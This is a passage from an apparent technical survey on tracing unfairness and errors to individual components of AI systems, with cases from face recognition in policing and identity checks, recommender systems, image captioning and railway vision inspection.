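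A matcher converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. If its training pictures included few East Africans, it may have learned few of the features that distinguish one East African from another, and will then give them similar lists. A sharper photograph shows each face more accurately, but the matcher still doesn't use the details that would tell those faces apart. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, found that five commercial face recognition algorithms rated people of the same sex or race as more alike. Grother and colleagues cite an earlier DHS study in which false positives were about a hundred times as common between people of the same age, sex and race as between people paired at random.

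Better pictures can reduce false positives indirectly, if the operator also sets a higher threshold. They raise the scores of people who really do match, so the higher threshold need not turn away more of them.

In a search through many faces, a small difference in the matcher becomes a large one. If f is the probability of a false positive in one comparison, and the search program simply makes N independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false positive is

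1 − (1 − f)^N

NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false match rate is 0.00003 overall for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. With 10,000 such people in the database, a search for someone who isn't there would produce a false positive 26% of the time. For a group with ten times that false match rate, it would do so 95% of the time. Not every search program works this way, and Grother and colleagues found a few, including one from the company Idemia, whose false positives showed no detectable difference between groups.

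### The quality check as a source of bias

Developers often use a face recognition model to build the program that scores a picture's quality before matching, so the scores may not be neutral. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020) examined four such programs with two recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, in *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias*.

On a set of photographs taken from many angles, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a thousand, FaceNet failed to match two pictures of the same person in 10.79% of pairs for White people, 31.34% for Black people and 33.90% for Asian people. ArcFace made far fewer errors, but its rates followed the same pattern, at 2.55%, 6.41% and 6.63%. The quality programs gave lower scores to pictures from the groups for which the recognition models had higher error rates.

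The program that predicted quality best runs a picture through 100 versions of the recognition model, each with a different random part switched off. If the versions produce similar results, the picture gets a high quality score. If the model's results are generally unstable for dark-skinned faces, the versions will produce different results for them, and the program will give even a well-taken picture a low score.

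Whether this is a mistake depends on what quality means. Sirotin and Vemury argue that quality is a property of the picture, not of the person in it. Terhörst and colleagues define it as how useful the picture is for recognition, and by that definition the low score may be correct, because the matcher is likely to fail. The first definition is safer for failure attribution, because an auditor who finds "poor quality" in the gate's log will naturally suspect the camera or the lighting, and may spend money on both while leaving the recognition model unchanged. Where testers count a failed quality check as a failure to acquire, as in the kiosk study, a weakness in the recognition model could also be recorded as a capture failure.

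One might instead use a program that measures only general properties of a picture, such as blur. In *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, Babnik and Štruc (2022) compared three such programs with five designed for faces. They used three recognition models and 20,000 pictures of 800 people, with equal numbers from each of four racial groups. For each group, they discarded the lowest-scoring pictures in steps and measured how far the false negative rate fell.

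With the face-specific programs, errors fell most for White people in nearly every combination, and the programs that worked best also tended to favour White people most. The general programs favoured no group consistently, but they were much less useful. With two of the three, the error rate rose as the pictures rated worst were removed. Babnik and Štruc conclude that much of the bias comes from the underlying recognition models.

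The same results could also arise if bad pictures caused most errors on White faces and the recognition model caused most errors on Black faces. Even a fair quality check would then help White people more, because discarding bad pictures removes only the errors those pictures cause. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to photograph people from every group under the same controlled conditions, degrade the pictures by known amounts, and see whether the quality scores fell equally across groups.

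### The decision threshold in a police search

The threshold is a component, even though it is only a number, because an operator can change it without changing anything else. A British test shows how much the results depend on it. UK police search a database of about 19 million custody pictures roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, and the software returns a list of candidates.

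The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested that software, which the company Cognitec made, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody pictures. It ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer had a picture in the database and 3,914 in which they did not, so the search should have returned nobody. The table shows how often each kind of search gave the right or wrong result at five thresholds.

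| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The software and the pictures were the same in every row. At a threshold of 0.70, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned at least one wrong person 71.6% of the time, and at 0.90 it never did. The low threshold is therefore a cause of those false candidates under the but-for test. The matcher is a cause of the difference between groups, because it scores two different Black women as more alike than two different White men.

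Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more correct matches, and it misses more for some groups than others. At 0.90, the difference in false candidates disappeared, but the software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people (83.0% for Black men).

The choice of measure also affects how biased the software appears. At 0.70, the rate of false candidates for Black people was about four times the rate for White people. At 0.80, it was more than a hundred times as high, although the gap had shrunk from 39 percentage points to about 5. The hundredfold ratio is very uncertain because the rate for White people was close to zero, with a standard error as large as the rate itself. For limiting how many people the police wrongly investigate, 0.80 is the better choice, even though the ratio is worse.

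NPL counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, a standard that is easier to meet in a small test. The difference at 0.85 between 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White women might well be real, but NPL considered the variation too small to assess with these volunteers. A 2023 NPL test of software from another company, NEC, has the same limitation. Computer Weekly reported that the test found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6. NPL's Tony Mansfield told members of parliament that a bias against Black people appeared at lower thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. The two companies use different scales, so NEC's 0.6 can't be compared with Cognitec's 0.85.

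### What the threshold test left out

NPL used good pictures, in focus and with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Its results therefore support NIST's point that false positives differ between groups even in good pictures, but they provide little evidence about blurred faces from security cameras. NPL's staff could also mark the eyes by hand when the software had trouble. They did this for 28 pictures, including some in which the software couldn't find the eyes. Only one picture remained unusable in the searches for people who were in the database, so the test nearly removed the detector as a source of error.

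The stored pictures can also be a weak point. In 2025 a Scottish review found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody pictures taken in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

The groups that false candidates come from also depend on whom the police search for, which is outside the software. False candidates mostly belong to the same group as the person in the submitted picture. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the false candidates ranked first. When NPL reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, their share fell to 9% and the share of White men rose from 4% to 29%. NPL concludes that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. That is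 true of each group's share of the false candidates, but Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests in those figures, so their share of the false candidates would still be roughly nine times their share of the searches.

The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false candidates are substantial. According to DESIblitz, police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that forces, after trying the higher threshold, lobbied successfully against it because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The supplier was responsible for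 the overlap in the matcher's scores, but the police chose the threshold, which determined how much of that overlap became false candidates.

They could also have changed the matcher. The tested version dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement, which it identifies as Idemia software, that could run without significant differences between groups.

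A trained operator and an investigator are supposed to check every match, so a false candidate need not lead to a wrongful arrest. NPL tested only the software, but in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on the whole process. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some acted without enough further checks. The picture, the matcher, the threshold and the investigator could therefore all be but-for causes of the same wrongful arrest.

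### Five identity checks tested end to end

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, studied whether online identity checks treat people equally. In these checks, a person photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the software decides whether the document is genuine, whether the selfie shows a live person, and whether the two faces match. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people who tried five commercial products at home on their own phones. The paper refers to the products by animal names.

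For each product, the team calculated how far a group's rate of false rejections could differ from the overall rate by chance. They resampled the participants 1,000 times, recorded the largest deviation of any group in each resample, and used those deviations to set one margin for all groups.

| Product | False rejections | Range treated as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
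| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

(The paper gives 63.1% as Hedgehog's upper limit, but its own margin of 8.2 points gives 61.3%.)

The ranges are so wide that Marmot could have rejected one group two and a half times as often as another and still passed as equitable. Hedgehog passed for every group while rejecting more than half of everyone tested, so a product can pass as equitable even if it is nearly useless.

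The study can attribute some failures to a product because the same people used all five products, in random order, with the same phones and documents. Old phones or worn driving licences alone can't explain Hedgehog's high rate, because the other products worked with them. Dingo's result for Black participants also suggests a cause in Dingo itself. Some of the other products may have had the same problem, since Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger also came close to their upper limits for the darkest skin tones. A similar pattern in four of the five products makes a shared cause more plausible, such as the phone's camera or a dark photograph on the identity card.

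The published results don't show which step inside Dingo was at fault. A rejection could come from the picture capture, the quality check, the document check, the test for a live person or the face matching. Three of the five products used matchers that NIST had tested, but the study doesn't give the products' real names, so a reader can't look up Dingo's matcher. Each person also took new pictures for each product, so an apparent difference between two matchers could come from how the apps told people to hold the phone. Fatima and colleagues left the analysis of causes to future work. They also excluded people who gave up partway, some of whom may have been unable to get an acceptable picture. As with the pictures lost before matching at the gate, excluding these people probably makes the early steps look better than they were.

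In *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, GSA said it planned to find out which step had the highest rate of false rejections, whether any step treated groups differently, and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. It planned to release the full peer-reviewed results in 2025. Recording the first step at which each person failed would answer the first two questions. To separate the effects of the apps from those of the matchers, the researchers would also have to run Dingo's selfies through Marmot's matcher and Marmot's selfies through Dingo's.

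Fatima and colleagues contrast their study with a DHS demonstration that tests the document check, the face matching and the test for a live person separately. A supplier can use those results to see which of the three to improve. But if an app's confusing instructions lead people to take dark selfies, testing the matcher on pictures from another source won't reveal the problem.

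## Recommender systems whose parts are each fair

A recommender system chooses which books, jobs or videos to show someone, usually by combining several models, often built by different teams. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that models which are each fair can form an unfair system, so the teams can't ensure that the system is fair just by testing their own models separately. They also proved that a system can be fair even if its parts look unfair.

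They use two kinds of definition. Individual fairness requires that people who are similarly suited to an outcome have similar probabilities of getting it. Group fairness compares averages, such as the rates at which a bank accepts equally qualified men and women. The examples below mostly use group fairness, which is easier to measure, and assume that everyone is equally qualified.

### Fair filters, unfair system

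Suppose a job site uses two filters to recommend candidates to employers. The first keeps people with ten years' experience, and the second keeps people with a certificate that has existed for only three years. In group A, the same people have the experience and the certificate. In group B, the older half has the experience and the younger half has the certificate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
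| Pass the first filter | 50% | 50% |
| Pass the second filter | 50% | 50% |
| Pass both | 50% | 0% |

The share of a group that passes both filters is

p₁p₂ + c

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates of the two filters and c is their covariance, which measures how much more often the same people pass both than they would by chance. For group A this gives 0.25 + 0.25, and for group B 0.25 − 0.25. Separate tests of the filters measure p₁ and p₂ but not c. To find c, an auditor has to run both filters on the same people and count who passes both.

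The separate rates do limit the share that passes both filters, which can't exceed the lower rate or fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1. With two 50% filters, it can be anything from 0% to 50%. With two 95% filters, it must be between 90% and 95%. Component tests are therefore more informative about lenient filters than about very strict ones, such as a recommender that shows ten items out of a million.

Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which the same fair classifier makes two independent decisions. In one group, everyone has a 75% chance of acceptance each time. In the other, half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If people apply twice and need one acceptance, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second succeed. If they need both acceptances, the figures are 56.25% and 62.5%, which favors the second group. Dwork and Ilvento consider the gap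 in the first case a technicality, because the second application brings individuals' chances closer together. An auditor who compared only the groups' acceptance rates would still report a new unfairness.

Their main example is online advertising, where two advertisers compete for one space. Suppose a jobs advertiser bids for half of all qualified people, regardless of sex. A seller of household goods bids for 60% of the women and 20% of the men, and always outbids the jobs advertiser. As a result, 20% of the women and 40% of the men see the jobs advertisement. The jobs advertiser notices the difference and starts bidding for every woman, which raises the women's rate to 40%. But if the women the seller bids for are exactly the mothers, no mother sees the jobs advertisement and every other woman does. An audit that compared only the rates for men and women would miss this, because the rates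 are equal.

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose one advertiser at random before looking at any bids, and let only that advertiser decide whether to take the ad space. This preserves the fairness of each advertiser's own choices, but the space stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser doesn't want it.

### Unfair filters, fair system

Two unfair filters can also cancel each other out. Suppose that within each group, passing one filter has no bearing on passing the other.

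| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the first filter | 80% | 40% |
| Pass the second filter | 40% | 80% |
| Pass both | 32% | 32% |

An auditor who tested either filter alone would find that it passed one group twice as often as the other. If the developer of the first filter responded by raising group B's pass rate to 80%, that filter would become fair, but the system would admit 32% of group A and 64% of group B.

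A designer may create this kind of balance on purpose. Dwork and Ilvento describe a school where the soccer team chooses first, and students who join it can't play in the orchestra. Suppose all the students are equally musical, and half of the athletic ones join the team. The orchestra could consider every athletic student who auditions but only a random half of the others, and accept 60% of those it considers. Every student would then start the year with a 30% chance of a place in the orchestra. But the orchestra would accept 60% of the athletic students who audition and 30% of the rest, so an auditor who saw only the auditions would wrongly report unfairness. If the school cancelled soccer, the same selection rule really would favour athletic students.

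Whether an overall balance is good enough depends on which outcome matters. If employers see only the candidates who pass both filters, a 32% pass rate for each group may be acceptable. If the site also sends emails about training courses to everyone who passes the first filter, that filter's bias causes a separate harm.

### A recommender that multiplies its scores

These theorems show that unfair combinations exist, but not how common they are. In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021) studied this question at Google for recommenders that multiply the scores of several components. Their first example is an imaginary bookshop that predicts how likely a customer is to click on a book and how highly the customer would then rate it.

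| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each score alone ranks the non-white authors first and last, with the white authors in the middle. Multiplying the scores puts both white authors on top, because it favours books that do moderately well on both over books that do well on one and badly on the other. Dropping a score isn't a good fix, since ranking by clicks alone would promote clickbait and ranking by ratings alone would promote books that few people open.

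Wang and colleagues measure fairness in two ways. The first is ranking exposure, which gives more weight to places near the top of the list:

exposure of a group = sum of rank^(−0.65) over its items

gap = |exposure of A − exposure of B| / (exposure of A + exposure of B)

First place counts as 1, second as 0.64 and tenth as 0.22. By this formula, each of the bookshop's scores alone slightly favours the non-white authors, with a gap of 0.11, while the product of the scores favours the white authors, with a gap of 0.29. The bookshop's components are exactly fair only if first and last place together count for as much as second and third place together. Exposure also does not depend on whether the customer wants the item.

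The second measure, pairwise ranking accuracy, does depend on users' preferences. It uses pairs of items, one from each group, where the user clicked only one. Group A's accuracy is how often the system ranked the A item higher in pairs where the user clicked it. The gap is the difference between the two groups' accuracies. If users' clicks reflect prejudice, the measure counts rankings that match that prejudice as accurate.

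### When fairness carries over

For exposure, Wang and colleagues prove that fair components make a fair system under certain conditions. The combined score is the product of two component scores, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose both groups have the same median log score on each component. Medians don't generally add as means do, but the two are equal in a symmetric distribution. So if each component's log scores and their sum are distributed symmetrically within each group, both groups also have the same median combined score.

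The theorem assumes that exposure differs between the top and bottom halves of the list but not within each half. Equal medians ensure that each group has half its items in the top half, but a user may look only at the first ten items.

The condition for pairwise accuracy is more technical. In the simplest case, the two components order every pair the same way, so their product keeps that order and has the same gap as they do. But designers add a second model because it sometimes disagrees with the first.

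### Fair components in simulated and real data

To see what would happen if a component were fair, Wang and colleagues adjust its stored scores and multiply them by the other components' scores again. They sort the items in each group by score, then give the top item in group B the score of the top item in group A, the second item the score of the second, and so on. This substitution test doesn't require training a new model.

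They tried it on two simulated datasets, each with two components and 1,000 items per group. In the first dataset, the two scores were independent. In the second, group B's items that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other. The table gives the exposure gap for the whole system.

| Components adjusted | Independent scores | Opposed scores in group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 |
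| First only | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Second only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.04, now favouring B | 0.25 |

Making both components fair nearly removed the gap when the scores were independent, but left almost half of it when they were opposed. The gap seems to remain because group B's products bunch in the middle. A high score on one component usually comes with a low score on the other, as with the job seekers who had either the experience or the certificate. Group A has more very high and very low products, so it takes most of the top places even though the medians are about equal. This explanation is likelier than the lack of symmetry that Wang and colleagues propose, because the simulated scores remain roughly symmetric after the adjustment.

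A second method of adjustment subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. On the opposed scores, adjusting only the second component this way reduced the gap to 0.15, but adjusting both left it at 0.39. Part of the larger gap may be an artefact, because the method produces negative scores, and two very negative scores multiply to a high positive one. An auditor who approved each adjustment separately would still have approved the system with the larger gap.

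Wang and colleagues studied a real recommender with three components, one predicting clicks and two predicting satisfaction. The system ranked pairs correctly 58.6% of the time for one group and 74.1% for the other, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The researchers first simulated fair components, using a version of the adjustment designed for pairwise accuracy, and then retrained the actual models with a penalty for unfairness.

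| Component made fairer | Gap in the simulation | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.022 | 0.013 |

In the simulation, each adjusted component had a gap of exactly zero, and adjusting all three removed 86% of the system's gap. Wang and colleagues attribute this reduction to correlation between the components, which makes them less likely to disagree about a pair. The remaining gap of 0.022 comes entirely from how the components combine. This is encouraging for developers of similar systems, but one recommender can't show that fairness in the components usually carries over to the whole system.

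The gap can also shrink because the system gets worse for the group it used to favour. In another version of the simulation, which matched the groups' overall scores, the gap fell to 0.024. Accuracy rose from 59% to 68% for one group but fell from 74% to 65% for the other, so an auditor should report each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

### Choosing which component to change

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components alone can't safely establish whether a system is fair. Interactions between components can affect performance as well as fairness. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, proved that a recommender can do no better than random choice when the models that preselect items are trained separately. A language model and its scaffold can interact too. An auditor therefore has to record every component's output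 for the same people or items, and measure the combined result.

Wang and colleagues' results partly support using component tests to decide where to intervene, even if those tests can't certify the whole system. Improving any one of the three components helped, and the simulation correctly predicted that improving all of them would help most. But it ranked the first satisfaction model as the best single component to repair and the second as the worst, and retraining showed the reverse. The data had changed slightly between the simulation and the retraining, and the penalty may have worked better on some models than on others. The simulation assumes a perfect repair, so a developer also needs to know how close to perfect each repair can get.

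Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a stronger example of a successful repair to one component. They asked a system questions to which a man and a woman were both correct answers, and counted how often it named only one of them. On eight of nine topics, the document search was more likely to pass the woman's Wikipedia article to the language model than the man's, yet on four topics the system favoured the man. Testing only the document search would have suggested a bias towards women on nearly every topic.

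Park and colleagues retrained only the reranker, the component that chooses which of the retrieved documents the language model receives. They did this separately for each topic, and the average gap fell by 51%. They needed the system's final output to decide which documents the reranker should prefer, so they gave the language model one document at a time and recorded whom it named.

Sometimes the part to change is the set of weights used to combine the models' predictions. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job site that recommends jobs by a weighted sum of predicted clicks and applications, with the same weights for everyone. If one group wants jobs that look attractive and another wants jobs that fit their background, the weights may suit only the larger group, even if the predictions are equally accurate for both. Tests of the two models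 would find no fault, and better models wouldn't remove the difference in how well the site serves them. The weights are a component, just as the police's decision threshold is.

Finding the right component also depends on what the operator records. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes a fairness audit of a content moderation system at three stages, using logged decisions, correctness labels and intermediate data, without access to the models' weights. Many operators keep much less. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a public employment agency in Barcelona whose analysts use a commercial platform to search for candidates. The agency shortlisted women less often than men for full-time jobs (9.0% against 11.9%) and slightly more often for part-time jobs (12.1% against 11.7%). The full-time gap doesn't show in the overall figures, where women made up 51.5%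 of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates caused the difference. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, and the agency keeps no record of the search words its analysts choose or of the people the platform filters out.

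## Repairing one stage at a time in image captioning and rail inspection

An auditor who has every stage's output can correct one output, rerun the rest of the system, and see whether the final result improves. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* with a system that captions photographs. They paid people online to make the corrections, which let them simulate better components without building any.

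The system has three components. The detector chooses words from a 1,000-word vocabulary to describe what is in the photo and gives each a score. An older statistical type of language model writes 500 likely captions from those words without access to the photo. The reranker compares the captions with the photo and chooses one.

### Corrections by hand

The team used 1,000 photos. Workers rated each caption from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5. Workers then corrected each component's output:

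- For the detector, they looked at the photo and the word list, and added or removed objects and activities.
- For the language model, they read captions without the photo and marked those that made no sense or were badly written. The team deleted these.
- For the reranker, they looked at the photo with the system's ten best captions in random order, and picked up to three. The caption with the most votes became the new result.

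After each repair, the team reran the later components and asked workers to rate the new captions. To test all the repairs together, the team made them in pipeline order, so that the people correcting the language model read captions based on the corrected word list. The full set of repairs cost at most $1,850, about half of it for the language model.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
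|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

For 46.1% of the photos, no worker picked the caption that the reranker had ranked first, though the system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

The table shows where a near-perfect repair would help most, which is not necessarily where most errors began. The reranker comes last, so a good choice among ten captions can make up for the detector's mistakes. The workers who chose captions also probably used similar standards to those who rated them, which favours the reranker repair. That repair can't help when all ten captions are bad, as most workers reported for 19.2% of the photos. With all three repairs, more than 80.8% of the captions were satisfactory, so the earlier repairs evidently added some good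 captions to the list.

The language model probably matters more than the small gain from repairing it suggests. Workers could only delete captions, so the repair could not add one the model had failed to write. In one photo, the detector correctly found a horse, but no caption described the unusual situation. Nushi and colleagues sensibly recommend combining a better detector with a language model that has more common sense, but their language-model repair did not simulate such a model.

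### When a better early stage makes the result worse

For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector's word list wrongly included "computer". When workers removed the word, the caption got worse. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it wrote about a person instead.

Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, while correcting both the objects and the activities raised it to only 68.0%. Correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%. That drop of 0.7 points is only seven photos and could be chance, but the workers' ratings of the captions' language also fell, from 4.51 to 4.43, as did an automatic score that compares captions with ones people wrote. The corrected activities sometimes gave the language model words it couldn't combine sensibly, as in "A woman holding an office".

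Nushi and colleagues point out that developers may have tuned a later component to suppress an earlier one's mistakes, so that correcting the earlier one causes new failures. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining the later component doesn't always solve this. They studied a system like one a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimates distances from a pair of cameras and other models use those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. When they replaced the distance model with one whose average error was lower (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the car detector, the detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100.

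The old distance model had an error of 1.32 for objects within 20 metres and about 1.1 for objects further away. The new one had an error of about 1.2 at every distance. It was better on average but worse far away, where most of the cars were.

With the new distance model, one of the two pedestrian detectors dropped from a score of 34.4 to 27.6. This was more surprising because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distances had become more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy images of distant pedestrians in the training data were confusing the detector. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

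The car detector scored 68.1 with perfect distances, so a test with hand-corrected distances would have made the distance model look well worth repairing, even though the first real improvement to it made the system worse. Nushi and colleagues suggest also simulating partial repairs by using only some of the workers' corrections, but they did not try it.

### Consistency rules in place of correct answers

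Hand correction requires people who can read each component's output and tell what it should have been. Chowdhury and D'Souza's method, SETA, needs no correct answers. They applied it to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects in the view from the front of the vehicle and sends certain kinds to one of five classifiers. For example, one classifier reads the limit on a speed sign.

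The tester runs the system on a picture and then on copies with added fog, snow, blur or noise. Rules called metamorphic relations specify what should stay the same. Every object the detector finds in an altered copy must also appear in its results for the original. The object's box must overlap the original box by more than 90%, and its label must not change. A classifier must give the copy the same label as the original.

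These rules only check consistency, so a detector that misses a signal in both pictures passes. As written, the first rule also passes a detector that finds nothing in the fog, because an empty list contains no new objects. SETA also compares which classifiers ran on the two pictures, but it counts any difference against the classifier. If the detector misses a speed sign because of fog, the speed-sign classifier never runs. When that run of the system counts as a failure, the algorithm adds a point to the classifier's total, although the detector made the mistake.

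A run counts as a failure if any component breaks any of its rules. SETA then calculates two numbers for each component i:

FC_i = failed runs in which component i broke a rule / all failed runs

α_i = FC_i / sum of FC over all components

The second number, α, is meant to be the component's share of responsibility. The first formula relates a component's errors to failures of the whole system, but the two are linked by definition, because a broken rule in any component makes the run a failure. The number of failed runs cancels out of the second formula, so α is the component's share of all the inconsistencies in the test, apart from the check on which classifiers ran.

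That share doesn't separate errors that start in a component from errors the component receives. Suppose fog shifts the detector's box around a speed sign in 60 runs, and in 40 of them the badly cropped sign makes the classifier change its answer. SETA would assign 0.6 to the detector and 0.4 to the classifier, although repairing the detector would prevent all 100 inconsistencies. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation, but argue that thorough enough rules would bring the scores close to causal ones. In this example, though, the rules catch every error and the scores are still misleading.

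### Results on the railway

The railway pictures came from RailSem19, a public collection of views from the front of trains. Only two of the five classifiers ran during the test. The table gives the published α scores for five of the ten kinds of corruption.

| Corruption | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
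| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

By the formula, each row should add up to 1, but the brightness row adds up to 1.05 and the impulse noise row to about 0.10. The numbers look more like the rates at which each component gave inconsistent results. If so, the detector was the least stable component under all ten corruptions. This may be partly because the rules are stricter for the detector, which has to keep every box and label in place, while a classifier only has to repeat one label.

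Chowdhury and D'Souza also checked the method on three image classifiers for which they had correct labels. SETA's accuracy estimates were within two percentage points of the true figures. It ranked the wrong classifier as the least accurate, but the bottom two differed by only 0.16 points. The larger problem is that none of the classifiers used another's output, so the check couldn't show whether SETA finds the component where an error started.

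A substitution test could show this without human labels. SETA already records where the detector put its boxes in the clean picture. The tester could use the clean picture's box to cut the speed sign out of the foggy picture, then give the crop to the classifier. If the classifier gave its original answer again, the shifted box would be a but-for cause of the change. If it didn't, the fog alone was probably enough to change the classifier's answer.

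### Two faults, and one or two repairs

Testing one repair at a time can also mislead when a failure has two causes. Suppose a photo shows a horse on a sofa. The detector misses the horse, and the language model would not have written about a horse on a sofa even if the detector had listed "horse". Repairing either component alone would leave the caption wrong.

In a second photo, the detector wrongly lists a blender, and the reranker chooses a caption that mentions it, although a good caption without a blender is available. Either removing the word or choosing the other caption would prevent the mistake. Nushi and colleagues describe a real caption that mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photo. The detector had given the word a score of only 0.57, the language model wrote an implausible sentence with it, and the reranker chose that sentence. They conclude that nobody can separate the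 three components' contributions to this error. Trying the repairs separately and together would at least show which are enough to prevent it.

In the next table, 1 means a correct caption and 0 a wrong one. A and B are the two faulty components for each photo.

| Repaired | Horse: both repairs needed | Blender: either repair suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
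| Both | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who repaired only one component at a time would conclude that neither component was at fault in the first photo. In the second, the auditor might ask for two repairs when one is enough.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a common way to divide credit among components. To calculate it, we repair the components one after another, record how much each repair adds, and average each component's contribution over every possible order. With the horse, the first repair adds nothing and the second adds 1. With the blender, the first repair adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each component comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each gets 1/2 in both examples.

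The scores are the same, but the practical advice is different. For the horse, a developer who can afford only one repair should make neither. For the blender, the developer should make only the cheaper repair. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does distinguish the two cases. With the horse, the failure depends on each fault only once the other is removed, so each has degree 1/2. With the blender, the failure already depends on each fault, so each has degree 1.

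Another way to separate them is to calculate the interaction effect directly. If v is the result after a given set of repairs, the interaction is

v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

This is +1 for the horse and −1 for the blender. An auditor should calculate it for each photo, because positive and negative values can cancel out. If half the photos were like the horse and half like the blender, either repair alone would correct 50% of the captions and both together would correct 100%, so the two components would appear not to interact.

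Something like this may have happened in the captioning study. The gains from the three single repairs add up to 27.5 percentage points, and the joint repair gained 29.1, so on average the components barely interacted. Yet some individual photos show clear interactions. Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations to detect interactions, but they report only the single repairs and all three together. They left out the three pairs, which they would also have needed to calculate Shapley values.

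### The cost of trying every combination

With n components there are 2ⁿ combinations of repairs. The general formula for the Shapley value of component i uses all of them:

φ_i = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of components that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the components in which exactly those in S come before i.

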